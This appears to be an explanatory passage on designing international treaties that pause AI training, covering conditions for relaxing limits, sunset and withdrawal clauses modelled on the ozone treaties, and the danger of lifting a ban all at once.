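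A good condition for relaxing the limits would reflect the danger, be easy to check and leave governments some freedom to change their minds, but these aims conflict. Anyone can check whether a year has passed without a serious AI accident, but a good record with today's models is weak evidence about much stronger ones, and someone who wanted the ban to continue could deliberately cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict.

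Finke therefore suggests borrowing from the ozone treaties. In 1985 governments did not know enough to agree on limits, so in the Vienna Convention they promised research. They added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so Finke would reverse the order. Countries would limit training first, then spend up to five years working out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A new organisation would propose those conditions. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

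This prevents the ban from becoming permanent by accident, as California's nuclear moratorium did. But a government that wanted to resume the race would only have to refuse every proposal until the time ran out. Any country could also leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke chose four months because a large data centre takes at least about that long to build, so members could respond to an outsider that was catching up. Scher and colleagues would give the agreement no end date and require a year's notice.

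Lifting a ban could itself be dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred warn in *Automation and Its Discontents* that a weakly supported ban on using AI would not stop investors from funding research while it lasted, so lifting it could release much more powerful systems all at once. Raising the limit on computing power in small steps, as Finke envisages, would reduce that danger and let inspectors study each generation of models before allowing the next. But small steps would not help if the first increase was already too large, and tests on weaker models might not reveal that it was.
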